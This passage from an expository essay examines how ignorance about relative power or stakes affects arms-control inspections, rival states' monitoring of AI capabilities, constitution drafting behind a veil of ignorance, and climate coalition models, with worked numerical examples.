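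The trade-off is more severe when the forbidden activity is harder to distinguish from permitted ones and when more sensitive secrets lie nearby. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. Factories that produce the material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a weapon is quick, and a state can pass it off as testing of ordinary explosives at any of its military bases. Inspectors enforcing the second ban would have to visit many of the places that an attacker would most like to know about.

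### Missiles, aircraft and palaces

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 nearly failed for this reason. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could count larger missiles in fixed silos, but these were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Soviet negotiators refused because they believed inspectors would study their other weapons. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept the proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into factories that held secrets about radar and stealth aircraft.

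In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed access to just one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles also made there. Both governments knew the Soviet Union might still be able to hide some violations, but they judged the risk acceptable. Soviet political leaders had also come to suspect that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

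It is hard to say how much of this change was due to the sensor. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, might have wanted a treaty enough to accept inspections that his predecessors had refused. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. This uncertainty is about domestic politics, though, rather than about who would win a war.

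Between the world wars, the great powers failed to limit armies and air forces. They did limit large warships, in the Washington and London naval treaties. They didn't need inspectors for this because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and they could rely on spies and newspapers to notice. Aircraft were much harder to monitor, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Conscription likewise let a country expand its army quickly. Inspection could have helped, since the Allies had used it in defeated Germany and even the French thought it had worked. France insisted on inspection in any wider agreement, but Britain refused.

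Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers worried about France finding out, as well as enemies. Britain had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and France might stop relying on that promise if it saw how little Britain could send.

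Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a more extreme example. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, and Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams.

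Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing whether inspectors' latest demands would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. But concern for the regime's safety gave Iraq a second reason to refuse, so its refusal was much weaker evidence than American officials thought. In a simpler model without this second reason, a state that refuses to open its arsenals reveals what is in them.

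Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if they had not threatened the regime, and that there would then have been no war. This seems too confident, because Iraq also had reason to doubt that the United States would ever lift the sanctions, whatever the inspectors found, and so had less reason to comply. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they discuss account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries. That figure includes all the spending on those arms races, and the trade-off could have caused a much smaller share.

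### What a rival can see of a state's AI

A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide. It takes a long time to build, needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and shows up clearly in satellite images. A rival can estimate its computing capacity from those images and public records. Advanced chips are small enough to smuggle, but few companies make them, so a rival can also use sales and factory output to estimate roughly how many a country has.

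Satellite images don't show what a data center's chips are doing. The building looks the same from above whether they are training a new model, answering office workers' questions or designing a weapon. A rival can test a model that a company has released, but not one kept for internal use. The longer companies keep their best models to themselves, the less outsiders can learn from the public ones. Training algorithms are even harder to observe, and a small team can carry a better one in their heads.

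Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, doubts that hardware is a reliable guide to a state's strength in AI. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he notes that new algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, which undermines forecasts based on hardware. Two states with the same number of chips could therefore differ widely in AI capability.

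Spies can fill some of the gaps. A government with a few well-placed agents inside a rival's leading laboratory might know a good deal about the lab's models and plans. But it would keep this secret, so the rival would not know what it knew, and relative power would still not be public information. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. He adds that even officials can't be sure how much their own side knows, because so much of it is secret within the government.

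By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, AI looks difficult to inspect. Its civilian and military uses overlap almost completely, as those of aircraft did in the 1930s. An inspector checking what a laboratory was training would also have to go where it kept its most valuable commercial and military secrets. A limit on the number or size of data centres would be much easier to check. It would resemble the naval treaties and share their weakness, since a state could keep to the limit and compete in whatever the treaty left out.

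### Whether ignorance about AI makes war more likely

Both of Fearon's explanations of war give reasons to worry about this opacity. A government with a powerful unreleased model has private information about the balance of power. If it claims to be ahead, its rival has little reason to believe it, since states have bluffed about their strength before. At a Soviet air show in the 1950s, the same bombers reportedly flew past more than once so that foreign observers would overestimate the fleet. A government that leads in AI might also want to look weaker than it is, to avoid alarming its rival, so the rival could learn little from either its boasts or its silence.

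The commitment problem could be worse. If advanced AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, nobody could make it keep its earlier promises, including any promise not to use the advantage. Its rivals might be happy to share the wealth the technology produced, but they couldn't count on being allowed to, which would give them a reason to start a preventive war.

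Drexler thinks that uncertainty about AI should make governments more cautious. Experts disagree about what current systems can do, and they can't predict which research will succeed. As AI takes over more of AI research, he expects progress to become both faster and less predictable. A technical lead also doesn't reliably become a military one. Tanks, strategic bombing and small drones all surprised the armies that used them, and an enemy would be developing countermeasures throughout a war. Because no state can be confident of winning an AI race, he argues that all of them should look for safer ways to be secure.

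These two arguments are partly about different kinds of uncertainty. An unreleased model is private information, but both states may be unsure whether it would win a war. Drexler's list includes both what an adversary has secretly developed or stolen and questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether computing power will remain a bottleneck.

A secret can still be less dangerous when neither state knows how much it would matter in a war. In the dispute over the province, B's secret changed its chance of winning by 0.4, and no procedure could guarantee peace when fighting cost each state 0.05. If B's secret is instead a better AI model, and nobody knows how much a better model would help in a war, the secret might change B's chance of winning by only 0.1. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, it would then be impossible to guarantee peace only if the combined costs of war were below 0.05.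 They are 0.1 here, so some procedure could guarantee peace. This is probably the best case for Drexler's view, because a state has little reason to hold out for more if even it doesn't know how much its secret would help.

This assumes that both governments recognise how little they know. Drexler himself points out that governments, and even officials within one government, may interpret the same uncertainty very differently. Where the evidence allows almost any conclusion, a leader who wants to believe his country is ahead will find experts who agree. If both leaders do this, they could be as overconfident as the two states that were each certain of winning the $100.

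A government that doubts it can win a race may still be afraid to stop. It might prefer a shared lead to an even gamble on dominance, but if it holds back alone, its rival may win. Uncertainty about the outcome makes the gamble less attractive, but it doesn't make holding back alone any safer. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on each side being able to check that the other is also holding back, which raises the problem of inspection again.

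### How disclosure could provoke an attack

Drexler acknowledges that the uncertainty might not last. It could become clear which side was going to win, and the other side might see this as a threat to its existence. He mentions that it could set off a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere off its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. A government that feared permanent defeat might gamble that its rival would respond only in kind.

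An honest disclosure could create the same fear. Suppose state A may be about to pull ahead in AI, and that its lead would reduce the value of the future to state B from 50 to 10. B could sabotage A's data centres, perhaps with a cyberattack. This would stop A six times in ten, but B would lose 12 through retaliation and reduced trade. If A is about to pull ahead, sabotage saves B an average of 24 (0.6 times 40). If not, it saves nothing. B should therefore sabotage A only if it thinks the chance that A is about to pull ahead is more than one-half.

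If B puts the chance that A is close to a breakthrough at 0.4, it waits. If A then opens its laboratories and B sees that the breakthrough is nearly complete, B attacks. If B instead puts the chance at 0.6, it attacks unless A opens its laboratories and B sees nothing alarming. Whether disclosure provokes or prevents an attack therefore depends on what it reveals and what the rival already believed.

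Allowing only reassuring disclosures would not solve the problem. Suppose again that B initially sees a 40% chance that A is about to pull ahead, and that A will accept an inspection half the time if it is not about to pull ahead, and never if it is. If A refuses, B's estimate rises to 40/70, or about 57%, which is high enough for B to attack. B would have waited if no inspections had been on offer, because A's silence would not have raised its suspicion.

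In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate them through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the threat of sabotage could create stability by deterring such bids. In the example, suppose that A would gain 40 by pulling ahead but lose 30 in equipment and research if it were sabotaged. Its attempt would succeed four times in ten and fail six times in ten, so its expected gain of 16 would be smaller than its expected loss of 18, and A would do better not to try.

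This kind of deterrence requires a good deal of information. B has to notice the attempt before it succeeds, so a long monitoring lag (the time between A's action and when B can observe it) would be dangerous. B also has to tell an attempt at dominance from an ordinary commercial project, which may use the same chips in the same building. Coe and Vaynman note that arms control becomes harder as false alarms become more common, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. Likewise, if B might attack A over a harmless project, A would gain less by holding back.

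A must also leave itself open to attack, because B's threat of sabotage would lose its force if A buried its data centres or scattered them across the country. But if A publishes their locations and lets B watch them to prove its restraint, it also gives B a list of targets. B might then prefer to sabotage A even without provocation. The INF negotiators could reduce this risk by keeping inspectors away from most military sites, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires that a rival can reach the most important ones. The arrangement might still work if attacking would hurt B enough to make it wait for a real bid for dominance, but B would have to be quite sure it could recognise such a bid.

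### What rival governments could tell each other about AI

Governments that want to reduce these dangers could exchange information about incidents, safety methods or capabilities. Reports of incidents, such as an AI system attacking computers without being instructed to, could stop a government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. These reports mainly describe conduct and usually reveal little about who is stronger, though a detailed account of what a system did would also show what it was able to do.

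Safety methods are harder to classify. Both sides benefit if neither loses control of its AI systems, so both have a reason to share methods for preventing this. Drexler lists safety standards and verification methods among the subjects on which rivals could begin to cooperate without giving up their current positions. But he also expects this work to produce knowledge with competitive uses. For example, a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably would also make it more useful to an army.

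Information about capabilities would do the most to correct a rival's mistaken view of the balance of power, but it is also the most likely to reveal that one side is about to pull ahead. Two governments that were roughly equal, and expected to remain so, could exchange it fairly safely. A government far more capable than its rival believed would have good reason to keep quiet, so governments may find it easiest to discuss capabilities when they would learn the least from doing so.

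Like the sensor at the missile factory, a device in a data centre might report whether a training run was larger than an agreed limit without recording the algorithm or the data. Drexler uses the term structured transparency for the general idea of letting a rival verify a specific constraint while everything else stays hidden. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the device would raise the chance of detecting a violation without adding much to the value of an attack. It would not measure how capable the resulting AI model was, and a state with better algorithms might make dangerous progress while staying below the limit.

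Both sides would also have to trust the device. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar problem with neutral inspectors, who could in theory report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. A government might not believe they would, because American spies joined supposedly international inspections in Iraq. It might also suspect that its rival had hidden a way to extract more data from a monitoring device or make it give false readings. Drexler expects AI to help by making provably secure software much easier to write, which he thinks has to happen before structured transparency can work on a large scale. Until then, rivals can agree to limits on the data centres and chips they can count, but they will have to guess at much of what happens inside them.

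## Constitutions written before anyone knows who will govern

Rival states usually begin a negotiation with some idea of which is stronger, but parties drafting a constitution may know much less about their relative power. Their rules should last for decades, and none of them can be sure who will win the third election under them, let alone the tenth. They are in much the same position as the two states dividing an unexplored seabed.

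The argument for ignorance is strongest here. A party that knew it would always govern would want a powerful president, weak courts and an electoral system that turned a small lead in votes into a large majority of seats, while a party that knew it would always be in opposition would want the reverse. If neither knows, each has a selfish reason to protect the loser. Neither side has a secret to bluff about, which removes the main cause of war in Fearon's model. If a party then loses an election, the protections it helped write give it a reason to wait for the next one instead of taking up arms.

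It is less obvious which rules people would choose if they did not know their place.

### Highest average or best worst case

Rawls's veil of ignorance, which he set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), hides people's wealth, class and talents from them. Harsanyi had used much the same device in the 1950s, but he and Rawls reached different conclusions.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) assumes that a person choosing between two societies has an equal chance of becoming any member of the one she chooses, or 1/n in a society of n people. He argues that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much she values each outcome. Because every position is equally likely, her expected utility in a society is the average utility of its members, so she chooses the society with the higher average. Pomona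 College's *Arguments against Utilitarianism* illustrates this reasoning with a self-driving car that can save either its one passenger or five people in the road. Someone who might equally be any of the six is five times as likely to be in the road as in the car, so she would want the car to save the five.

Rawls thought that choosing the rules of a society was a different kind of decision. The people behind his veil have no evidence about what position they will hold, so he thought it unreasonable for them to stake their whole lives on unfounded odds. He argued that they should instead follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst result is best. This leads to his difference principle, a standard for judging institutions by how well the worst-off person does under them.

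Suppose a country's citizens are split evenly between two parties and must choose between a constitution with a dominant president and one that makes the government share power with the opposition. The numbers below show how much each result would be worth to the people concerned.

| Constitution | Winner's supporters | Loser's supporters | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant president | 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
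| Shared power | 55 | 35 | 45 | 35 |

Harsanyi's reasoning favours the dominant president, and Rawls's favours shared power. Ignorance makes people impartial in both cases, but impartial people may still accept rules that are harsh on the loser if the winner gains enough from them.

Harsanyi thought the maximin rule was plainly irrational. He imagined a New Yorker who can have a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that she can reach only by plane. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so under the maximin rule she must stay in New York however safe the flight is, in effect acting as if the worst outcome were certain. Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. If a person must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, her choice shows whether she puts the candidate's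 chances above or below one-half, even if she doesn't think in those terms.

Rawls also argued, more importantly for constitutions, that people should not agree to terms they might be unable to honour if things turned out badly. Citizens who had accepted the dominant president and ended up with 10 might refuse to abide by the agreement. Harsanyi could reply that the numbers should already include the damage from any revolt, but then drafters would have to estimate that damage in advance.

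Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the dispute to different moral ideals. In his reading, Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity among people, while Harsanyi's represents an ideal of impersonality that treats everyone's utility as part of a single total. If Moehler is right, a better theory of how to choose under uncertainty will not settle which of them described justice correctly. To predict what real parties will write, we still need to know how they treat risk and how much they know.

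### Uncertainty that drafters really have

According to an Econlib post, Buchanan's standard example of real uncertainty is accident liability law. People know their jobs and incomes, but hardly anyone knows whether they will one day injure someone or be injured. Almost everyone therefore has a selfish reason to want a rule they could accept in either position.

Drafters can increase this uncertainty by making a rule permanent. Nobody can yet predict which governments a permanent budget limit would bind, whereas the programmes hurt by a one-year limit would be known in advance. Fearon's warning that long-lasting terms are worth holding out for applies less here, because a party that cannot tell which terms will favour it does not know what to hold out for. Brennan and Buchanan add that nobody can expect a private advantage from agreeing last, because everyone will live under the same rule.

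Thinking about the distant future influenced some of the delegates who drafted the United States constitution in 1787. George Mason, a rich Virginia planter, argued that the upper classes should care about the rights of the lowest, because within a few years their own descendants would be scattered among them. But no delegate had to fear that his descendants would be enslaved, and the constitution protected slavery. Uncertainty about the future gives people a reason to protect others only if they or their descendants might one day be in the same position.

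A constitution can also create uncertainty for the politicians who later govern under it. Vermeule calls provisions that do this veil rules. For example, the American constitution now delays any change in the pay of members of Congress until after the next House election. Members who vote for a rise can't be sure they will still be in office to receive it.

Brennan and Buchanan's argument depends on caution as well as uncertainty. They imagine a rule that lets one randomly chosen citizen decide who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would reject it, despite having the same chance of becoming this dictator, because the possible losses are much greater than the possible gains. These people are protecting themselves and might be no more impartial than before.

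Suppose the numbers in the table now measure each party's political influence, and each party cautiously counts every point it falls short of 40 twice, because it might not survive for long in so weak a position. If each has an even chance of winning, the dominant president is worth 35 to each party and shared power is worth 42.5, so they agree to share power. Without this caution, both would have chosen the dominant president.

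Now suppose that before they sign, both parties see a reliable forecast that gives one of them a two-in-three chance of winning. To the favourite, the dominant president is now worth about 53 and shared power about 47. To the other party, they are worth about 17 and 38. The favourite therefore wants the dominant president, while the other party wants shared power. A less decisive forecast would not have divided them, because the favourite prefers shared power until its chance of winning passes about 59%. Cautious parties can therefore know something about their prospects and still agree to protect the loser.

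Caution doesn't always produce fair rules, though. A party of landowners that fears losing its estates may insist on a veto over land reform. The veto would rule out the landowners' worst outcome but leave people without land worse off. The landowners can ask for it because they know what they own, even if they don't know who will win the next election.

### What drafters know about their own strength

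Constitutions often follow the collapse of a regime, when the groups that brought it down have to decide how the country will be governed. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that their choice depends on whether they know the balance of forces. If they know one group is stronger, that group writes its advantage into the rules. If nobody knows who is stronger, they choose checks and balances and protections for whoever loses, and he expects these constitutions to be the most stable. If they know they are evenly matched, they may end up in a civil war. To avoid one, they often adopt democracy as a temporary solution, which may not last.

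The danger from a known, even balance is surprising because in bargaining models of war, two sides that know they are equally strong can divide the prize equally. But offices are harder to divide than land. If one party is sure to win the presidency and the other is sure to win parliament, each will want to give more power to the office it expects to hold, and neither can force the other to give way. They could still compromise, but each would have to trust the other to respect the limits on its office after taking power.

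Ecuador shows how a known imbalance of power can affect the rules. Its 2008 constitution gave more power to the president, Rafael Correa. It was democratic in the sense that 64% of voters approved it, but his opponents had good reason to think he would use the new powers against them for some time.

Critics of the veil argument object that drafters usually know a good deal about their prospects. Horowitz, in *Constitution-Making*, describes people working in a crisis, often determined not to repeat a bad experience and often distrustful of one another. Bernhard, in *Institutional Choice and Democratic Survival in New Democracies*, reviews studies of the constitutions that Eastern European countries adopted after communism. All of the studies explain the results mainly by the self-interest of the politicians who controlled the process.

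Self-interested politicians who know their position may still protect losers. Bernhard recounts political scientist Stein Rokkan's explanation of why Western European countries adopted proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The smaller conservative parties feared that a winner-take-all system would wipe them out, so they were willing to let workers vote only if the new system made it easy for small parties to win seats. The young workers' parties agreed because they had few allies and could come first in only a few districts. Both sides wanted protection because they knew fairly well how weak they were or might soon become.

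Corrales (2006) argues in *Power Asymmetries and the Origins of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that the main cause of lasting constitutions is the balance of power itself, not ignorance about it. A government gives up power only under pressure, he argues, so the opposition has to be almost as strong as the government to win protections worth having. If the opposition is weak, the constitution will create a dominant president, and the opposition's anger will make the country less stable. The weaker side therefore has the least bargaining power, even though it needs the most from the agreement.

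If the opposition is much stronger than the government, Corrales expects the government to avoid an agreement because it is unsure how it would do in an election. In his account, uncertainty can prevent a new constitution, whereas under the veil argument it should help produce one. The two accounts may differ because the government already benefits from the existing rules. Ignorance about future elections can help two parties choose between new constitutions, but a government that would rather have no new constitution can refuse to negotiate.

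Corrales also points out that the rules for choosing drafters can make the sides more or less equal. At the 1787 convention each state had one vote, which gave the smaller states more bargaining power than their populations would have. By contrast, all adult men could vote for the German assembly that met in Frankfurt in 1848, yet it contained no peasants and very few shopkeepers.

Corrales draws on Venezuela since the 1940s, Latin America in the 1990s and the United States in 1787. Cases like these make it hard to separate his explanation from Przeworski's, because parties of nearly equal size are also the least able to predict who will win. The most useful evidence would come from countries where the parties were evenly balanced but the results were predictable, for instance because voters rarely left their own ethnic party, or where one side was much stronger but no election had yet shown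 it.

### Courts as insurance

Constitutional courts can be used to test these ideas across many countries. Through judicial review, a court can strike down laws that violate the constitution, which constrains the government and protects the opposition. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg compares this power to insurance. A party that might lose the next election accepts limits while it governs so that the same limits will restrain its successors. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg therefore expects drafters to create more powerful courts when they are less certain who will hold power.

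This resembles the veil argument, but it doesn't require the drafters to be ignorant of who will govern. A party that was certain to lose would want a strong court even more, as long as it still had enough votes to create one. Mexico's judicial reform of 1994 may be an example. The same party had governed for about seventy years with compliant courts when President Ernesto Zedillo made the judiciary more independent and expanded its power to review laws. *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy* (Finkel, 2005) explains the reform as protection for a ruling party that could no longer count on winning. The party lost the presidency in 2000.

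Italy after the Second World War fits the theory only partly. The Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court during the drafting of the constitution, when they could not be sure of governing. Their decisive win in the 1948 election made them lose interest in this insurance, and the court did not begin work until 1956. The Communists and Socialists had opposed the court during the drafting because they thought judges should not overrule the people's representatives. By Ginsburg's reasoning, they should have wanted it too, since they were just as likely to need it. They championed it only after the election left them in opposition.

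Ginsburg first tested his theory on Eastern Europe, where he compared the design of constitutional courts with the strength of the largest party in the legislature. He reasoned that a dominant party would feel less need for protection. The region had few new courts, so the comparison can't rule out many other explanations.

In a later and much larger study, *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2014) used data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They compared each country with itself at different times, so that permanent differences between countries would not distort the result, and allowed for the possibility that countries copy one another. They found substantial evidence that domestic electoral politics drives the adoption of constitutional review, but no general evidence that federalism, international norms or the spread of ideas does.

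This is good evidence that politicians adopt judicial review for their own reasons. It is weaker evidence about what they knew, because election data can show that a contest was close but not how confident the drafters were. Politicians can also adopt review on paper without giving judges enough independence to use it.

*Institutional Foundations of the Uneven Global Spread of Constitutional Courts*, which covers 172 countries and 80 adoptions of a constitutional court between 1947 and 2019, disputes the claim that foreign influence doesn't matter. Even after controlling for electoral politics, it finds that countries were more likely to create such a court if they worked with the Venice Commission, a European body that advises governments on constitutional law and promotes these courts. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Ginsburg and Versteeg studied constitutional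 review of any kind, including review by ordinary courts as in the United States, while the later study looked only at specialised constitutional courts. Politicians might want review because they fear losing, and then take advice about what kind of court to set up.

Fear of losing an election can't explain every court, however. Garlicki's *Constitutional Court of Poland* begins the court's history in 1982, when Poland was under martial law and the Communist party did not have to compete for power.

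### When one side learns that it is dominant

Constitutional protections insure the losing side only if they last until that side needs them, and Bolivia's do not seem to have lasted. Evo Morales became president in 2006, but his opponents controlled the Senate and several regional governments, so he had to negotiate a new constitution with them. The version that took effect in 2009 allowed a president only one re-election and counted terms begun under the old constitution, so Morales could run in 2009 but not in 2014.

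In 2008 the opposition had enough power to obtain a term limit. Morales won the 2009 election easily, and his party took two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, after which the opposition was too weak to defend the limit. The new majority selected the candidates for a new constitutional court, which ruled in 2013 that his first term did not count toward the limit. In 2016 voters narrowly rejected a proposal to let him run again, but the court removed the limit in 2017 anyway. Verdugo (2019), in *The Fall of the Constitution's Political Insurance*, concludes that a constitutional court may help destroy the protections that, under insurance theory, it is supposed to guard.

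In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski explains why winners ever give up office by comparing elections to repeated coin tosses. The winner gets a fixed share of what the parties are competing for, between half and all of it, and the loser gets the rest. A winner could refuse to hold another election, but the loser might respond with violence. If both expect to take turns, they may prefer to keep to the rules, and the arrangement is then self-enforcing.

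Suppose the benefits of power are worth 1 a year and, like the income from the disputed province, have a total value of 10. If the parties fight, each loses 1 and the victor keeps all the benefits from then on. With even odds, fighting is worth 4 to each party. Now suppose a constitution gives the winner of each annual election 0.9 and the loser 0.1. If a party that has just lost has an even chance in every later election, it can expect 4.5 from those elections. Its total is then 4.6, which is more than it can expect from fighting, so it accepts defeat.

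Suppose both parties learn that the loser will win only one election in ten. Keeping to the rules is then worth about 1.7 to the loser, less than fighting, so it rebels. If the constitution had given the winner only 0.6 a year, accepting defeat would still have been worth about 4.2, slightly more than fighting. Fairer terms therefore help a constitution survive the discovery that one party is much more popular.

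Fairer constitutions offer much less protection if the dominant party also becomes better able to win a fight. Under the fairer constitution, that party can expect about 5.8 from keeping to the rules, compared with 4 from a fight at even odds. If it takes control of the army and the police and its chance of winning a fight rises to 80%, breaking the rules is worth 7. The loser's threat to resist then no longer deters it, even though the constitution and the voters are the same. A dominant party often does not need to fight, because it can change the rules through a court or legislature it controls. Its opponents then have to decide whether resistance is worth the risk.

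Protections for the opposition do seem to help, at least for a while. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer (2021), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, studied constitutions adopted around the world between 1900 and 2015. They compared changes in democracy before and after a country adopted a new constitution with changes elsewhere over the same period. Their results support the view that constitutions agreed between several political groups strengthen liberal democracy by protecting the opposition from arbitrary use of executive power. They expect the benefit to be larger in the first years, while the groups that made the bargain are still present and about as strong as they were then. Later governments may be strong enough to break the bargain.

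## Climate agreements signed before and after countries know their stakes

Unlike a party that loses an election and must still live under the constitution it helped write, a country that gains little from a climate treaty can stay out and still benefit when other countries cut their emissions. Economists call this free-riding, and they have built a series of models to test whether a veil of uncertainty makes it less tempting.

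The unknown in these models is which countries will gain or pay most. This resembles relative power but differs from it because, if climate talks fail, each country makes whatever cuts suit it and there is no fight to win or lose. But a country that climate change would barely harm loses little without a treaty, so it can hold out for better terms, as a state can if it expects to win a war. A country facing severe damage has a weak bargaining position even if it has a large army.

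### Joining first, cutting later

In the standard model, countries first decide whether to join an agreement and then decide how much to cut their emissions. A country's stake is what it gains from each unit of emissions that any country cuts. Its own cuts cost it half the square of the amount, so a cut of 2 costs 2 and a cut of 6 costs 18.

A country with a stake of 2 that acts alone will cut 2 units, because any further cut would cost it more than it would gain. The members of an agreement, together called a coalition, act in their joint interest. Each cuts by the sum of all the members' stakes, because each unit cut benefits all of them.

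No authority can make a country join, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing. Economists call a coalition stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. The models assume that a country considering leaving expects the remaining members to keep cooperating but to cut emissions less, because they would no longer take its stake into account. They also assume that a country joins if it would do equally well in or out.

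### Three countries before and after learning

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and that they are more alike before they learn their stakes than afterwards. Suppose three countries will have stakes of 1, 2 and 3, but none knows yet which it will have. All three then expect the same average stake, 2.

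If all three join at this point and never learn more, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18, and can expect 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one leaves, it cuts 2 and the others cut 4 each, for a total of 10. The country that left can expect 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, so it gains nothing by leaving, and all three join.

If they learn their stakes before deciding whether to join, their payoffs are as follows.

| | Stake of 1 | Stake of 2 | Stake of 3 | Sum |
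|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5.5 | 10 | 13.5 | 29 |
| All three join | 0 | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| The country leaves and the other two stay | 10.5 | 18 | 22.5 | 51 |

The country with a stake of 1 would have to make the same expensive cuts as the others but get only a third as much benefit as the country with the largest stake, so it stays out. The other two can't sustain an agreement between themselves either, because the country with a stake of 2 would get 9.5 from it, compared with 10 if nobody cooperated. Total cuts are therefore 6 units instead of 18. If the stakes had been closer together, at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 for example, the two countries with the most to gain would have formed a coalition without the third. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information could make the world worse off.

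The agreement signed before countries learn their stakes looks fragile, because each country is indifferent between joining and leaving. It is more stable if the countries expect to learn their stakes after joining but before making their cuts. A country that joined would still expect 18, but one that stayed out would expect only 17, the average of the payoffs in the bottom row. If the outsider turned out to have the largest stake, the other two would have less to gain and would make only small cuts.

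But learning after joining creates a different problem. The country that discovers its stake is only 1 gets nothing from the agreement, and would get 10.5 if it left while the others stayed. It can't leave, because membership in the model is fixed before the second stage. So the agreement is self-enforcing when the countries sign it, but after that it depends on a commitment that the model simply assumes. The seabed treaty has the same weakness.

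### Many countries

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty: Does the Veil of Uncertainty Help?* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) extended the model to any number of countries and compared three assumptions about learning. With no learning, countries never discover their stakes. With partial learning, they discover them after joining but before cutting emissions. With full learning, they know their stakes before they decide whether to join.

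With more than three countries, uncertainty about their stakes no longer leads all of them to join. Only three join under no learning or partial learning, however many countries there are. Under full learning, only the two with the largest stakes join.

Suppose ten countries have stakes from 1 to 10. They would cut 550 units if all of them cooperated and 55 if none did. On average, they cut 88 under no learning or partial learning, and 74 under full learning. The veil helps only a little in this example, since knowing the stakes too early reduces cuts by 14 units, while free-riding keeps cuts more than 460 units below full cooperation even when nobody knows the stakes.

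Most of the harm comes from countries learning their stakes before they join. Compared with no learning, the ten countries' combined payoff is about 17% lower under full learning but only about 1% lower under partial learning. The small loss under partial learning occurs because countries outside the agreement adjust their cuts to their own stakes, which is wasteful when all countries have the same costs. If two countries each cut 2 units, the total cost is 4, but if one cuts 1 and the other cuts 3, the same total reduction costs 5.

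Governments could therefore sign early and keep funding research, as long as they could hold one another to the agreement. In a related paper, *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) treat the Kyoto Protocol as roughly a case of partial learning. Countries agreed in 1997 on emission limits for 2008 to 2012, and scientists published updated assessments in between.

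### Uncertainty about the size of the problem

So far the countries have known their total gain but not how it would be shared. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003) separates this distributional uncertainty from uncertainty about the whole problem, such as how much damage a given amount of warming will do everywhere. When scientists resolve the second kind, every country learns the same thing about its own stake, so the news doesn't divide them.

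Suppose three countries know that they will all have the same stake, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they never find out which, each cuts 6 and expects 18, as before. If they do find out, each cuts 3 when the stake is 1 and 9 when it is 3, and their average payoff rises to 22.5. All three join either way. Learning helps because they no longer cut too much when the problem is small and too little when it is large.

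Kolstad's own results are less clear. In his model, each country chooses whether to cut its emissions. Cutting costs it 1 and brings every country the same benefit, which may be high or low. If the benefit is 0.4, cutting is worthwhile for a group only if it has at least three members, because 3 × 0.4 is more than 1. If the benefit is 0.16, the group needs at least seven. A coalition of exactly the minimum size is stable, because if one member left, the rest would stop cutting and the country that left would be worse off.

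If the two benefits are equally likely and the countries never learn which is true, they act on the average of 0.28, and four join. If they learn after joining, only a coalition of three is stable, because a fourth member could leave knowing that the other three would still make cuts whenever the benefit was high. If the high benefit has a one-in-ten chance, six countries join without learning. With learning, a coalition of three or seven is possible. Learning can therefore make the coalition smaller or larger, even when every country learns the same thing.

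Kolstad gets the same result when each country is uncertain about its own stake, because countries still decide whether to join based only on averages. He points out that countries in his model can commit only once, before they learn anything. The model therefore can't test the main claim for the veil, that countries agree more easily before learning than after.
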